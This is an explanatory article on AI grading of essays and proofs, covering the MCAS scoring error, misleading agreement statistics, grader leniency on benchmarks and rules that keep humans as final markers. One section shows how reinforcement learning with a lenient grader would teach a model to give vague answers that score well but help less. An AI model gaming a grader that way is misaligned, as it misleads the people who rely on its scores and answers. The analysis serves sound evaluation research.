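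In 2025, a different kind of failure gave the wrong score to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on MCAS, the Massachusetts state test, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem. When an assistant superintendent there re-marked three essays, one was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7. The state blamed a temporary technical issue, so the case is weak evidence of how strict the program normally is.

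The errors show the limits of spot checks. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes a human check on 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8. If the errors were spread evenly, about 140 of the roughly 75,000 checked essays would have had faulty scores. Ordinary disagreement between markers could easily hide that many in an overall agreement figure. A separate alert for any gap of five or six points would be more likely to catch them.

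The Center for Assessment (2026) notes that large language models are starting to be used alongside these older systems. No More Marking, a British assessment company, reports in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that it has used both human and AI judgement on nearly half a million pieces of pupils' writing.

### What "within one point" means

Companies and exam bodies often report how many of a program's marks are within one point of the human mark. This standard is very easy to meet on a short scale. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets a maximum of 1 or 2 points for short answers. A grader that gave every short answer 1 point without reading it would always be within one point of the human.

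CoGrader, a company that sells an AI essay grader, announced in November 2026 that its program was within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers. For short answers the figure was 99.7%, slightly lower than if every answer had been given 1 point. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026), which reports these figures, also gives an exact agreement of 80.4%. That figure is more informative, but it probably overstates how well the program would do on ordinary answers, because the test answers came from published scoring guides and training materials for markers, which include answers that Texas chose as clear examples of a particular score. The program also uses the published scoring guides for calibration, so any overlap with the test answers would have raised its agreement further. It marks only practice work,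 and a teacher reviews each score.

In New Zealand, the program was within one point of the human on 99.8% of its marks for single criteria, which run from 0 to 4. On the content criterion for one question, Dong and Darr counted 77% of the human marks as a 3 and another 18% as a 2 or a 4, so a program that always gave a 3 would have been within one point on 95% of them.

| Grader | Exact match | Within one point | QWK |
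|---|---|---|---|
| NZQA's program | 84% | 99.7% | 0.77 |
| Giving every script a 3 | 77% | 95% | 0 |

A grader that gives every script a 3 has a QWK of zero, because its marks contain no information about which scripts are better. Disagreements are also easier to see on a longer scale. On question totals out of 16, the New Zealand program matched the human mark exactly on 40.1% of scripts and was within one point on 84.5%. NZQA chose these scripts for human checks, and many were difficult, so the program may do better on the rest.

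Good agreement with human graders on each criterion can hide a halo effect, in which the mark for one criterion influences the others. The program's marks for content, language and structure had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 with one another, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the human marks. Its separate marks are therefore less useful for showing a student which skill to work on.

### When the answers come from other models

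Researchers also use language models to mark other models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A lenient grader raises the scores of the models it marks. If Grayzel's 200 olympiad proofs were a benchmark, the success rate would be 28.5% with the experts as graders, 30.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 44% with Gemma-4-31B. A developer who switched graders from DeepSeek to Gemma would see a gain of 13.5 percentage points even though the proofs were the same.

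Comparisons between models can survive a lenient grader. If its error rates are the same for every model's answers,

observed gap = (true-pass rate − false-pass rate) × true gap

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 53 of the 57 good proofs and 25 of the 143 bad ones. The difference between those two rates is about 0.75, so a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as 7.5, with the better model still ahead. The order can change if the grader's error rates differ between the models, for example because it favours its own company's solutions, as o4-mini did on the USAMO proofs.

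Using a lenient grader in training can change how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader often passes one kind of wrong answer, training will encourage that kind of answer.

Thakur and colleagues' trivia test gives figures for an example. GPT-4 Turbo passed 96% of right answers, 2% of answers that named the wrong thing and 66% of answers that were too vague. Suppose it graded a model in training, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the model has a probability q of being right when it gives a specific answer, then

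expected reward for a specific answer = 0.96q + 0.02(1 − q)

A vague answer earns 0.66 on average, which is more than a specific answer earns when q, its chance of being right, is below about 0.68. The training would therefore teach the model to be vague on those questions. Its scores from the same grader would rise while its answers became less useful. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and a newer grader might pass fewer vague answers, but the same reasoning applies to any fault that a grader often misses.

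A strict grader harms training mainly when it gives no partial credit. Some methods have the model attempt a problem several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the average. If every attempt at a hard proof gets zero, including one that was half right, no attempt scores above the average and none is reinforced. Taking one mark off every attempt would do no harm, because the differences between their scores would stay the same.

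### Who should give the final mark

England doesn't allow AI to be the only marker for regulated qualifications, which include school exams but not degrees. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that the regulator, Ofqual, defines an assessor as "a person". The rule still allows AI to work alongside a human marker. The European Union's AI Act instead classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and permits them on conditions that include human oversight.

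British universities are trying tools that assist markers. The education technology body Jisc has been piloting three marking tools since September 2025, and according to HEPI's *Dear DfE… Show Your Workings* (2025), none of them replaces the human marker. Copeland (2026) notes in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that companies already advertise AI grading inside course software.

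The case for having a human decide the final mark rests partly on the limits of language models. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* argues that these models lack true understanding and human-like judgement, and that even experts struggle to explain how a model produces a particular output. Copeland adds that students who get AI feedback lose access to their teacher's expertise, and that many distrust AI as a marker.

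Human graders are inconsistent too. The strictest and most lenient of the trained raters of German essays differed by more than one level on a four-level scale, so a student's result could depend on who marked the essay. A single model at least applies much the same severity to everyone. Its average error is also easier to correct, because one anchor set is enough for the whole class, whereas an exam board would need its examiners to mark enough of the same work to estimate how severe each one is.

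This is a good argument against using human marks uncorrected, but it doesn't justify leaving the final decision to a model. Removing Nova Lite's average severity still left 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. An offset would not have helped the student in Lowell who got 0 for an essay worth 6. In such cases, someone needs to reread the work.

Exam bodies can't afford to have people read every script, so they use human markers where a mistake matters most. New Zealand selects about 16,500 scripts for human marking, roughly 10,000 of them near the pass boundary, where NZQA has found that the marking program is less accurate. The human markers don't see the program's score, so their marks are an independent check.

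Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could check fewer boundary scripts, or let people review the program's scores instead of marking without seeing them. Reviewing would probably be quicker, but a reviewer who has seen the score may be reluctant to change it by a mark or two, even though that can decide whether a student near the boundary passes.
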